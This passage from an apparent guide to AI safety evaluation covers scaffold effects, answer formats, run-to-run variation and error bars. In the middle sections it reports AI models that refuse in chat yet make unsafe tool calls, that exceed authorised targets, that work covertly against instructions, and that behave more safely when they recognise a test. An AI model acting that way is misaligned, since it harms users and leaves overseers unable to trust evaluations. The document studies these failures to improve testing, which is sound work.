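| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 40% to 66% for DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT-5.2, and nothing for Llama 4. The added text also told workers to consider the options, so that instruction may account for some of the recovery. A small test on 50 BBQ items gives similar evidence. DeepSeek lost 28 points with Gringras's version of map-reduce but 4 with the version in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, which shows workers the original question.

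The prompts inside a scaffold also affect scores. Gringras compared chains of four calls that differed only in their instructions. Neutral instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points for every model, while instructions to search aggressively for bias lowered it by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. In many of the new errors, the model answered "unknown" to a question that could be answered from the passage.

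The 7.3-point fall is real for anyone who sends multiple-choice questions through this scaffold, but few products do that. Ordinary agents still risk losing information when a scaffold splits a task. A user's instruction to leave a certain folder alone could disappear in the same way as an answer option. In Gringras's traces, words from the system prompt reached every worker, although that doesn't show that the workers followed the instructions.

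### Multiple choice or free text

The loss of options made Gringras suspect that answer format itself mattered. He gave five of the models 220 items with and without options. Each model received both versions directly and through a scaffold that showed every worker the whole question, for a total of 4,400 responses.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Free text | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
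| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (not a safety test) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The models looked safer in free text on all three safety tests and less knowledgeable on MMLU. Their ranking also changed. GPT-5.2 beat Opus on sycophancy with multiple choice, 57.1% to 42.1%, but lost to it in free text, 60.0% to 75.0%. With only 70 sycophancy items, this reversal may be partly due to chance. On the 500 multiple-choice items of the main study, Opus led GPT-5.2 by 6.5 points.

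These differences may reflect the grading method as well as the answer format. A program extracted the letter from multiple-choice answers, while another language model graded the free text. A lenient grader would make the free-text answers look safer even if the models behaved identically. Gringras had a language model audit 30 free-text answers to BBQ and found no sign of leniency. That is a small check on one benchmark, and he acknowledges that grading by humans who don't know the source would be stronger.

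In an earlier version of the study, Gringras detected refusals on XSTest and OR-Bench by searching for keywords. He later switched to the language-model grader he had registered. The keyword method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For example, DeepSeek's handling of borderline requests appeared to worsen by 14.2 points under the keyword method but to improve by 3.6 points under the language-model grader. Scaffolds make models write more, and the keyword method counted some of that extra reasoning as partial compliance.

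### How far the scaffold results reach

The benchmarks measure bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal, which are stand-ins for the harms that worry people most. Gringras didn't test help with weapons, hacking or deliberate deception, where scaffold effects could be quite different in size and direction.

His ReAct scaffold also did not closely resemble a working agent. It had a calculator, a notepad and a tool that searched only the prompt, and the model used a tool in 3,517 of 14,441 recorded runs. The scaffold called the model again only after a tool call, so about three quarters of the runs were single responses with extra instructions. The small effect of ReAct is therefore weak evidence about agents that browse the web or edit files.

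Claude Opus 4.6 built most of the test pipeline and was also one of the six models tested, so small choices in prompts or answer extraction could have favoured it. When Opus is excluded from the results, the map-reduce effect shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remains clear, while the effects of ReAct and the critic are no longer statistically significant. Gringras has published the code and wants an independent team to repeat the study with a pipeline built by a different model.

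A mistake in the settings also capped scaffolded responses at 1,024 tokens, half the planned limit, which probably made some of Gemini's answers unreadable. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, ReAct lowered Gemini's score by 1.6 points if unreadable answers are counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points if they are excluded.

### Which way the error runs

In a test of dangerous capabilities, a weak scaffold makes the model look safer than it is. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed how the harness handled memory, without changing the model. A hacking test run with the original harness could have missed a similar share of the model's ability. People who want to misuse a model can choose their own scaffold, so evaluators should use the strongest one they can build and treat the result as a lower limit on the model's ability.

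A refusal test has a different weakness, because the bare model may refuse requests that the deployed agent carries out. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on matched harmful requests with and without tools. The tools could, for example, transfer money, retrieve patient records or change a student's grade. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. A simple program checked the calls for 20 forbidden actions and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless runs.

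The tool versions named the tools explicitly, so the wording changed along with the scaffold. The models were also smaller than today's leading ones. Within the tool tests, though, adding safety reminders to the system prompt cut the share of refused requests that led to unsafe calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B and from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. A test without the deployed system prompt can therefore also make an agent look more dangerous than it is. A low rate of unsafe calls can be misleading too. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, but only because it called a tool for just 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

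*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reproduces the gap in other open models, using plain harmful requests. It also finds that a model can write a refusal and still make the tool call.

Safeguards outside the model are also part of the configuration. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards" went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases on a new test, and that Astra did so in 0%. The announcement states this condition only for Sol, so readers can't tell from it whether Astra also ran without safeguards.

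### When the model recognises the test

Even with the deployed scaffold, a model may behave differently in a test than in deployment if it detects that it is being tested. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance. Fake company names, implausibly convenient files or the familiar style of a benchmark prompt could reveal a test.

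It is less settled whether recognising a test changes how a model behaves. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises several experiments that altered what models wrote in their reasoning about being tested. Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that such reasoning reduced covert actions, in which a model secretly works against its instructions. Aranguri and Bloom found in 2026 that it made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often on a set of dangerous requests. But Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, also in 2026, found that it had little effect on the benchmark answers of open reasoning models.

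*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that when Abdelnabi and Salem changed models' internal signals of test awareness in 2025, the effect on safety-relevant behaviour differed between models in both size and direction. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that different ways of reasoning about a test go with different behaviour, and advises evaluators to report each way of reasoning separately instead of giving one overall rate.

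Counting how often a model mentions a test doesn't show whether awareness of the test affects its behavior, because models can act on what they know without writing it down. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found such mentions in fewer than 5% of responses in every condition for 11 of 15 models, which is reassuring about the tasks in that experiment. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a 2026 experiment in which models trained on invented documents about how evaluations work got safer scores on safety benchmarks without ever mentioning a test.

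Recognition alone could produce the fall from 12% to 8%. Suppose the new model recognises 40% of the requests as tests and breaks the rule on 2% of those and 12% of the rest. A perfect grader would then flag 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 12% = 8% of its responses. If real users' requests never look like tests, the new model would break the rule on 12% of them, the same rate as the old model. Adding more test requests of the same kind wouldn't reduce this bias.

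Evaluators can estimate how large this bias might be by changing the cues. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' own values slant their answers, added an explicit note that the task was an evaluation. The slant shrank for almost all models and nearly vanished for Claude Opus 4.7. If the models had already silently recognised the test, the note should have changed nothing, so the paper treats the change as evidence that they hadn't. This rules out full recognition, but a model that had only suspected a test could also have reacted to the note.

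The opposite change makes the test look more like real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) recommends rewriting prompts in the style of deployment, varying the templates, and including control changes that shouldn't affect the score. It also found that different measures of test awareness hardly agreed, so a low result on one doesn't show that a model is unaware of being tested.

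### What to fix and what to vary

For a comparison between two models, evaluators should decide on the configuration before they see any scores and use it for both. They can then change parts of it deliberately in side tests:

| Part of the setup | Fix before the main test | Vary in side tests |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Version, internal prompts, tools, permissions, memory and safeguards | The deployed scaffold, and one that splits tasks if the product may do so |
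| Answer format | Wording, options and grading method | The same items as multiple choice and free text, with one grader for both |
| Budget | Reasoning effort, output and time limits, guaranteed memory and the shutdown limit | More generous limits, to see whether the score still moves |
| Cut-off or unreadable responses | Whether they count as violations | The score under each rule |
| Signs of a test | The same prompts and surroundings for both models | Realistic rewrites, and an explicit note that this is a test |

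Identical settings can be unfair to some models, as the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses show. If a developer built a model to use a particular kind of memory, evaluators can publish one result with a common scaffold and another with the developer's own scaffold, as long as they compare each only with results of the same kind.

A later change to the setup may make old scores unusable. Terminal-Bench's version numbers indicate whether evaluators can still use them. The first number changes when the tasks or the agent's environment change, and evaluators must then rerun the test. The second changes when only the grading changes, so evaluators can regrade old responses. A change in the third number leaves old scores valid.

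Changing one setting at a time requires few tests, but it can miss combinations that matter, such as low reasoning effort on the Standard harness. Testing every combination of two scaffolds, two answer formats and two levels of reasoning effort takes eight tests, or 3,200 responses per model with 400 prompts. An evaluator who can't collect that many could try all eight combinations on a random 100 of the prompts, then run the full set only where the scores differ.

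## Repeating the runs

Even when evaluators fix every setting, a second run of the same model on the same prompts usually gives a different score. How many runs a test needs depends on where the differences come from and how large they are.

### Where the variation comes from

The most familiar source of variation between runs is sampling, the random choice of each token. Responses to the same prompt often differ even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so a sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and that order can change with the hardware and with the other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, which then affects the rest of the response.

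Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent each harmful request five times to small open models at temperature 0. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B to 17.6%. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the random choices, doesn't guarantee identical responses either. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) reports that vLLM, a popular program for running models, can give different results with the same seed when it processes requests in batches.

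Agents have further sources of variation. A command may time out in one run and finish in the next. In some tests, a second language model also plays an attacker and generates a new conversation each time.

The grader can also give different labels to identical responses. Larsen isolated this effect using prompts that had five identical responses, where only the grader could make the labels differ. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 such prompts with Llama's responses and 9 of 154 with Qwen's. The grader ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed.

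A technical fault can hide this variation. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, sent the same responses to graders several times and at first got identical replies in 99.8% of the repeats. Logged response identifiers showed that the service passing on the requests had stored the first reply and was returning copies of it.

### Ten runs of each coding agent

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured run-to-run variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs. They tested three open models with two scaffolds at two temperatures and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories (step-by-step records of an agent's work). Ordinary software tests decided whether each bug was fixed, so grader randomness did not affect the results.

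The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points. Temperature 0 didn't reduce this variation for any combination, and three of the six standard deviations at that setting were above 1.5 points. If two agents get one run each and the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 2.1 points from run-to-run variation alone, so a reported improvement of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

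The trajectories usually separated early. For one model, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens were identical. The agent then planned to search for a particular piece of code in one run and to check the source code in general in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

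Results on long tasks don't always vary more between runs, however. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports little run-to-run variation in simulated therapy sessions of ten turns, and attributes this to randomness averaging out over the turns. By contrast, a bug fix passes or fails as a whole, so one early choice can decide the result. Many conduct tests are also scored all-or-nothing, since a single unauthorised action counts as a violation.

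Bjarnason and colleagues tested only open models, but more capable models also vary between runs. On the long office tasks in *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), the best of three attempts scored about 8 points higher than a single attempt, averaged over four recent models.

### Refusals that change between runs

Larsen's study, the closest safety equivalent, sampled responses to 876 harmful requests from four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A grader labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response had the same label as the majority of the five responses in 98.7% of cases at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0.

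These figures are somewhat too high because the response being tested is one of the five that determine the majority. If the five split three to two, a response picked at random matches the majority three times in five. If the evaluator leaves that response out of the count, it never matches, because the other four are either tied or split three to one the other way.

Repeated runs differ much more in which requests are flagged than in how many. Some requests change from refusal to compliance and others change the other way, so most of the changes cancel, and 90.3% agreement doesn't mean the violation rate is wrong by 10 points. If the changes are independent, this level of agreement gives the overall rate for 876 prompts a standard deviation of about one point between runs.

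The changes were also concentrated in certain subjects. Of 112 requests identified by keyword as concerning copyright, 89% had fewer than 16 of 20 responses with the same label. None of the 15 self-harm requests varied that much. Safety training may give a model clearer instructions about self-harm than about reproducing song lyrics.

### Small tests vary more

In other safety tests, the variation between runs also depends strongly on the number of items. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) reports results for 100 adversarial prompts with five seeds. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports three runs of each test, and its means and standard deviations are consistent with groups of about ten and six tasks. The last column of the table below gives the largest standard deviation that independent responses would produce, which occurs when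 both outcomes are equally likely on every item.

| Source | Items | Runs | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Coin-toss maximum (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | 500 | 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 2.2 |
| *From Detection to Refusal* | 100 | 5 | up to 4.8 | 5.0 |
| *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios*, social tasks | about 10 | 3 | 5.8 to 11.5 | 15.8 |
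| The same source, expense tasks | about 6 | 3 | 0 to 9.6 | 20.4 |

A standard deviation from three runs is a rough estimate, and the zero in the last row probably reflects luck as well as consistency.

A test's overall score can be stable across repeated runs even when its component scores vary. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, the main success rate had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points over three seeds. The rate at which one model obeyed instructions planted by an attacker varied more (57%, 46% and 47%) because it was calculated from fewer cases. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) describes its overall attack success rate as relatively stable over three runs of 60 cases, but the number of successful attacks changed in 14 of its 30 categories, which had an average of two cases each.

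### How far repetition reduces the error

If an evaluator runs each of *n* items *K* times and averages the results, the variance of the average is

variance = (between-item variance + within-item variance / *K*) / *n*

and its square root is the standard error. Between-item variance measures how much the items differ in their probability of a flag. Within-item variance measures how much repeated responses to the same item differ, averaged over the items. Miller derives this formula by treating the items as a random sample and the responses to each item as independent.

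Suppose that the evaluators in the invented example run the old model five times on the 400 requests and get these results:

| Flags in five runs | Requests | Total flags | Within-item variance of each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 294 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 26 | 130 | 0 |

The grader flagged 240 of 2,000 responses, or 12%. For a request with *c* flags in *K* runs, the estimated within-item variance is *c*(*K* − *c*) / (*K*(*K* − 1)), which is 0.2 for one or four flags in five runs. Eighty of the 400 requests have that value and the rest have zero, so the average is 0.04. The flag rates of the 400 requests have a variance of 0.0736. Subtracting the 0.04 / 5 = 0.008 due to variation between runs leaves a between-item variance of 0.0656.

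With one run, the standard error is √((0.0656 + 0.04) / 400), or 1.62 points. It falls to 1.46 with two runs, 1.36 with five and 1.32 with ten. It cannot fall below 1.28 however many runs the evaluators do, because repeating the same 400 requests gives them no information about other requests.

The ordinary formula gives a valid standard error from a single run, here 1.62 points. Evaluators need repeats to reduce that error or to find out how much of it comes from random variation between runs. In this example, the standard deviation between runs on the same requests is √(0.04 / 400), or one point. Two runs of the old model would differ by four points or more only about once in 200 pairs, so this variation alone is unlikely to explain the fall from 12% to 8%.

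Error bars from repeated runs can be too narrow for two reasons. An evaluator who treats the 2,000 responses as 2,000 independent requests gets a standard error of 0.73 points, about half the correct 1.36. The second mistake is to calculate the error bar only from the differences between the five overall scores, which leaves out the variation due to the choice of test requests. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises Terminal-Bench's confidence intervals for this second mistake.

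Overall scores are also a poor way to estimate run-to-run noise, because each run gives only one, and the results for individual items contain much more information. In Wang's simulation of 100 items and five runs, the noise estimate based on overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate based on item results.

Lowering the temperature may reduce noise with less compute than repeating the runs, but Miller advises against it unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that lower temperature. Suppose temperature 0 always gave each request's more common result. The 70 requests flagged one time in five would never be flagged, the ten flagged four times in five would always be flagged, and the score would fall from 12% to 9% without making the model any safer for people who use it at its normal temperature. Real effects can be larger. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents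 solved 31.4% of its tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

### New prompts or more runs

With a budget of 2,000 responses, the evaluators could run 400 requests five times or 2,000 different requests once. The standard error is 1.36 points for the first plan and 0.73 for the second. For a fixed total of *T* responses, the variance is

variance = (*K* × between-item variance + within-item variance) / *T*

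which is smallest when *K* is 1. New prompts therefore beat new runs whenever they cost nothing extra and come from the same population as the old ones.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found the same on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of using the same number of calls on new questions first and then on new wordings. In a second experiment, with prompts from AILuminate, noise between repeated calls contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average. Those calls repeated only the grading of fixed responses, so they don't show how much the tested models' responses would vary.

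But prompts often do cost extra. An expert may need an hour to write one, and an agent task may need its own simulated company. The best number of runs per item is then roughly

*K* = √( (within-item variance / between-item variance) × (cost of a new item / cost of one more response) )

If a new item costs 20 times as much as another response to an existing item, the values in the example give an optimum of 3.5 runs per item, so three or four would be a good choice. If the costs are equal, the optimum is below one, so a single run is best.

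More runs are also the right choice if the evaluators care only about these particular requests, such as a company's list of 400 things its model must never do. The standard error then excludes between-item variance, and five runs reduce it from 1.0 to 0.45 points. Repeats also help more when comparing two models on the same prompts, because much of the between-item variance cancels.

Evaluators should fix the number of runs in advance and publish the average rather than the best run. Readers often can't check whether they did, since fewer than one in four of the 628 papers in Anand's audit stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once.

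### When the training seed changes

The formula assumes that chance affects each response separately, but a training seed can affect all of them together. The seed determines, for example, the order in which a model sees its training examples, and two models trained on the same data with different seeds can end up with different tendencies. As Wang points out, results for individual items from one model can't reveal this kind of noise. Adding more prompts doesn't reduce it.

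Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models on harmless questions and answers, five times for each combination of model and dataset, changing only the seed. They measured how many of 440 unsafe requests each version fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters fulfilled from 73% to 82% of the requests, depending on the seed.

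The researchers sampled those responses at temperature 0.7, so part of the nine-point range comes from random sampling. But at these rates, independent sampling would give a standard deviation of at most 2 points, and five scores would typically span less than 5 points. The training seed probably accounts for much of the rest, although this was the widest of many ranges.

Fine-tuning made the models more harmful for every seed tested, so that conclusion doesn't depend on luck. The effect of temperature was less certain. On average, the Llama models were more harmful at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but a researcher who had trained only one version could have found the opposite.

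Capability scores can also vary between training runs, even without deliberate sampling. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a company preprint, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek with three different seeds. Tested at temperature 0, the three versions scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap was larger than every effect of data or training method they had measured. The lowest-scoring version also left out the requested answer line on 41% of items, compared with 10% and 3% for the others.

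Whether a developer needs several training runs depends on the claim. To claim that one finished model breaks the rule less often than another, the developer can test just those two models. To claim that a new training method reduces violations, the developer should train several models with each method. If changing only the training seed gives scores a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two methods with one model each has a standard error of at least 2.8 points, however many prompts the test contains.

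### Counting over several attempts

With several responses per request, evaluators can calculate three different rates. The table uses the old model's five runs and counts each flag as a failure.

| Measure | Definition | Result for *k* = 5 | Safety question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate | Share of all responses that are failures | 12% | How many failures should we expect if each user asks once? |
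| At least one failure in *k* | Share of requests with a failure in *k* attempts | 26.5% | Can an attacker succeed by trying again? |
| No failure in *k* | Share of requests with *k* safe responses | 73.5% | Does the model stay safe when it does the same job repeatedly? |

The last two rates always add up to 100%. The 26.5% also includes false flags, which accumulate over attempts just as real violations do.

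An evaluator with more runs than *k* should use all of them. If a request has *c* failures in *R* runs, its chance of at least one failure in *k* attempts is

1 − C(*R* − *c*, *k*) / C(*R*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and is zero when *b* is larger than *a*. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, uses this formula with four runs per task. For a request with one failure in five runs, four of the ten possible pairs of runs include the failure, so the chance for *k* = 2 is 40%. Averaged over all 400 requests, the rate is 16%.

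These figures depend on how the failures are spread across requests as well as on the average rate. If every request had the same 12% chance of failure, 47% of them would fail at least once in five attempts. The figure in the table is lower, at 26.5%, because the failures are concentrated in a few requests. A model that always failed on the same 48 requests and never on the others would also have an average rate of 12%, but retrying would gain an attacker nothing.

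In Larsen's study, 454 combinations of prompt and model, about 13% of the total, had at least one compliant response in 20 attempts. Retrying would have worked well on these, because the median expected number of attempts before the first compliant response was two. The other 87% had no compliant response in 20 attempts.

In capability tests, which count successes, pass@*k* is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, and pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. One agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' study solved 34.4% of its tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. If the tasks were cyberattacks, the 52.9% would matter most for an attacker who could retry unnoticed, while the 15.5% would matter more if one failed attempt would alert the target.

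Evaluators should choose *k*, the number of attempts per request, to match the number that a real attacker or user could make. Four safe responses to a request are weak evidence that the model handles it safely, since a model that violates the rule 20% of the time would give four safe responses 41% of the time.

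## Putting error bars on one model's score

### Which rate the interval is for

The width of an error bar depends on the quantity being estimated. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on a fixed set of test questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. The same percentage can estimate both, but generalized accuracy needs a wider interval because a different set of questions would have given a different score.

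The variances from the old model's five runs (0.0656 between requests and 0.04 within them) give the error of a single run for each estimand:

| Flagged rate to estimate | What varies by chance | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| On these 400 requests | The responses | 1.00 | 10.0% to 14.0% |
| On a fixed collection of 500, from which the evaluators drew these 400 at random | The responses and, slightly, the choice of requests | 1.15 | 9.7% to 14.3% |
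| On all requests of this kind | The responses and the choice of requests | 1.62 | 8.8% to 15.2% |

The middle row applies when evaluators save money by running only part of a published test. Here they ran 80% of the requests, so only 20% of the between-request variance counts toward the error bar.

With one response per request, the evaluators can't calculate the top row because they can't measure how much responses to the same request vary. The usual formula then gives 1.62 points, which is right for the larger population but too wide for the fixed set. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, shows this for GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. NIST lets evaluators choose the estimand as long as they state it. Someone deciding whether to release a model will usually want the larger population, because users won't restrict themselves to the test prompts.

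### From 48 flags to a standard error

The figure of 1.62 points follows from the labels in a few steps. Write 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass, so that the 400 labels have an average of 0.12. Each flag lies 0.88 above the average and each pass 0.12 below it. The variance is the average squared distance:

(48 × 0.88² + 352 × 0.12²) / 400 = 0.1056

The variance of one label, 0.1056, equals 0.12 × 0.88, which is the *p*(1 − *p*) in the textbook formula. If the labels are independent, the variance of their sum is 400 × 0.1056. Dividing the sum by 400 to get the average divides the variance by 400², which leaves 0.1056 / 400 = 0.000264. The square root is 0.0162, or 1.62 percentage points.

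The shortcut *p*(1 − *p*) works only for labels of 0 and 1. Miller points out that Meta's Llama 3 report also used it for tests with partial marks, where it tends to make error bars too wide. It also makes them too wide when scores are averaged over repeated runs. For the old model's five runs, the shortcut still gives 1.62 points instead of the correct 1.36.

Adding the variances requires independent labels, and multiplying the standard error by 1.96 requires enough labels for their average to follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Safety tests often meet neither requirement.

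### Prompts that share a template

Writers of safety tests often make many prompts from one template, such as a story about a novelist who needs realistic details, and insert a different crime each time. If the story gets a model to explain one crime, it will probably work for some of the others, so evaluators learn less from ten such prompts than from ten unrelated ones.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for data that come in groups:

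clustered SE² = simple SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*)

*sᵢ* and *sⱼ* are the labels of two different prompts from the same template, *s̄* is the overall average, and the sum covers every such pair in both orders. With an average of 0.12, two flags add 0.77 to the sum, two passes add 0.01, and a flag with a pass subtracts 0.11. These amounts roughly cancel when flags fall on templates at random, but when flags are concentrated in a few templates, the sum is positive and the standard error grows.

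Suppose the 400 requests come from 40 templates with 10 variants each, and that labels within a template have a correlation of 0.2. (At 0 the labels would be unrelated, and at 1 all variants of a template would get the same label.) The average product for a pair is then 0.2 × 0.1056 = 0.0211. There are 40 × 10 × 9 = 3,600 ordered pairs within templates, which add 3,600 × 0.0211 / 400² = 0.000475 to the variance. The total variance is 0.000739, so the standard error is 2.7 points instead of 1.6.

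Survey statisticians get there faster with the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (variants per template − 1) × correlation = 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8

The 400 requests give about as much information as 400 / 2.8 = 143 independent ones, so the 95% interval runs from 6.7% to 17.3%. Writing more variants of each template would barely narrow it. With 100 variants per template, or 4,000 prompts in all, the standard error would still be 2.3 points, while 400 templates with one prompt each would lower it to 1.6.

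The correlation of 0.2 is hypothetical, and real correlations vary a lot. Miller compared clustered and simple standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, the clustered error was 3.05 times the simple one. The ratio was 1.88 on a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, and 1.10 on another reading test.

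Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much less reliable a score becomes when the same number of problems comes from fewer templates. A small mathematics model answered school problems from GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of each problem from a template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. Ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, but they contained the score for the full collection 99% of the time with 100 templates and 51% with 10. The correlation between results on problems from the same template was about 0.74. For bugs from the same software project in SWE-bench Verified, it was typically below 0.04. The layout of a safety test doesn't show how strong this correlation is, so an evaluator has to estimate it from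 the labels.

That estimate becomes unreliable when there are few templates. The cluster bootstrap, a common method, repeatedly draws whole templates from the test at random and recalculates the score. In Qiu's experiments, its intervals contained the true value 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two code projects, and never with one, since a single project contains no information about how projects differ. Qiu got better results by estimating the correlation from separate data, such as earlier models' results on the same test, and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the tests with few sources. The adjustment did not work for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where coverage was as low as 76%.

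Groups of requests count as clusters only if they would be different in another version of the test. The 400 requests contain 300 on fraud and 100 on weapons, and the two topics are flagged at different rates, but the mix adds no chance error if every version of the test has the same 300 and 100. Qiu demonstrated this on a set of 500 mathematics problems. Ordinary intervals covered the true score 58% of the time when each draw took all the problems from a random selection of subject and difficulty groups, and 99% of the time when the mix stayed fixed.

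### Small test sets

The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results are approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against relying on the theorem with fewer than a few hundred items. Many safety tests are that small, at least once evaluators split the score by subject.

One simulation study drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 sets of results for each at every test size. With 100 items, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse with fewer items. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95% coverage.

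Averaging coverage over all possible rates understates the problem for safety scores, which are often close to zero. With a true rate of 5% and 100 independent prompts, the normal interval contains the true rate only 88% of the time, based on exact binomial probabilities. When chance produces only one or two flags, the estimated rate is too low, and so is the standard error calculated from it, so the interval is both badly placed and too narrow. With no flags, the interval has zero width.

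The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate for the true rate instead of from the observed rate. It keeps every candidate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate. With *z* = 1.96, the ends are

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Flags | Flagged rate | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
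|---|---|---|---|
| 48 of 400 (all requests) | 12% | 8.8% to 15.2% | 9.2% to 15.6% |
| 6 of 100 (weapons only) | 6% | 1.3% to 10.7% | 2.8% to 12.5% |
| 3 of 25 | 12% | −0.7% to 24.7% | 4.2% to 30.0% |

When the true rate is 5% and the test has 100 prompts, the Wilson interval contains the true rate 97% of the time. On the full test of 400 prompts, it is nearly the same as the normal interval, so Bowyer and colleagues' argument doesn't undermine the 12% result, though it does matter for the weapons figure.

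A simple Bayesian interval does about as well. It treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on the results. After *k* flags in *n* responses, the possible rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k* + 1, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 3 flags in 25, this gives 4.4% to 30.2%. The method did well in the simulations partly because they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that it assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, its coverage was generally still at least as good as the normal interval's. Wilson's method also performed well, without assuming any distribution of true rates.

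Both methods still assume independent items. A rough fix for templates is to put the 143 effective requests into the Wilson formula, which gives an interval of 7.6% to 18.3%. In the paper's simulations of small grouped tests, the normal intervals' coverage was still too low after clustering, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups reached the right level.

### Modelling items, templates and graders

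This kind of model is called hierarchical because it has several levels. The individual labels are at the bottom, and the templates are above them, each with its own flagged rate. The template rates come from a distribution whose average and spread the model estimates from all 40 templates.

In Bowyer and colleagues' version, the template rates follow a Beta distribution. If the average is 12% and the correlation 0.2, the estimate for a template with 10 variants is

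(flags + 0.48) / (10 + 4)

as if each template came with four extra responses at the average rate. A template with 4 flags in 10 gets an estimate of 32% instead of 40%, and one with no flags gets 3.4% instead of zero. Ten labels are weak evidence about a template, so the model pulls its estimate towards those for the others. It also includes the uncertainty about the spread itself, which makes the interval for the overall score wider when there are few templates.

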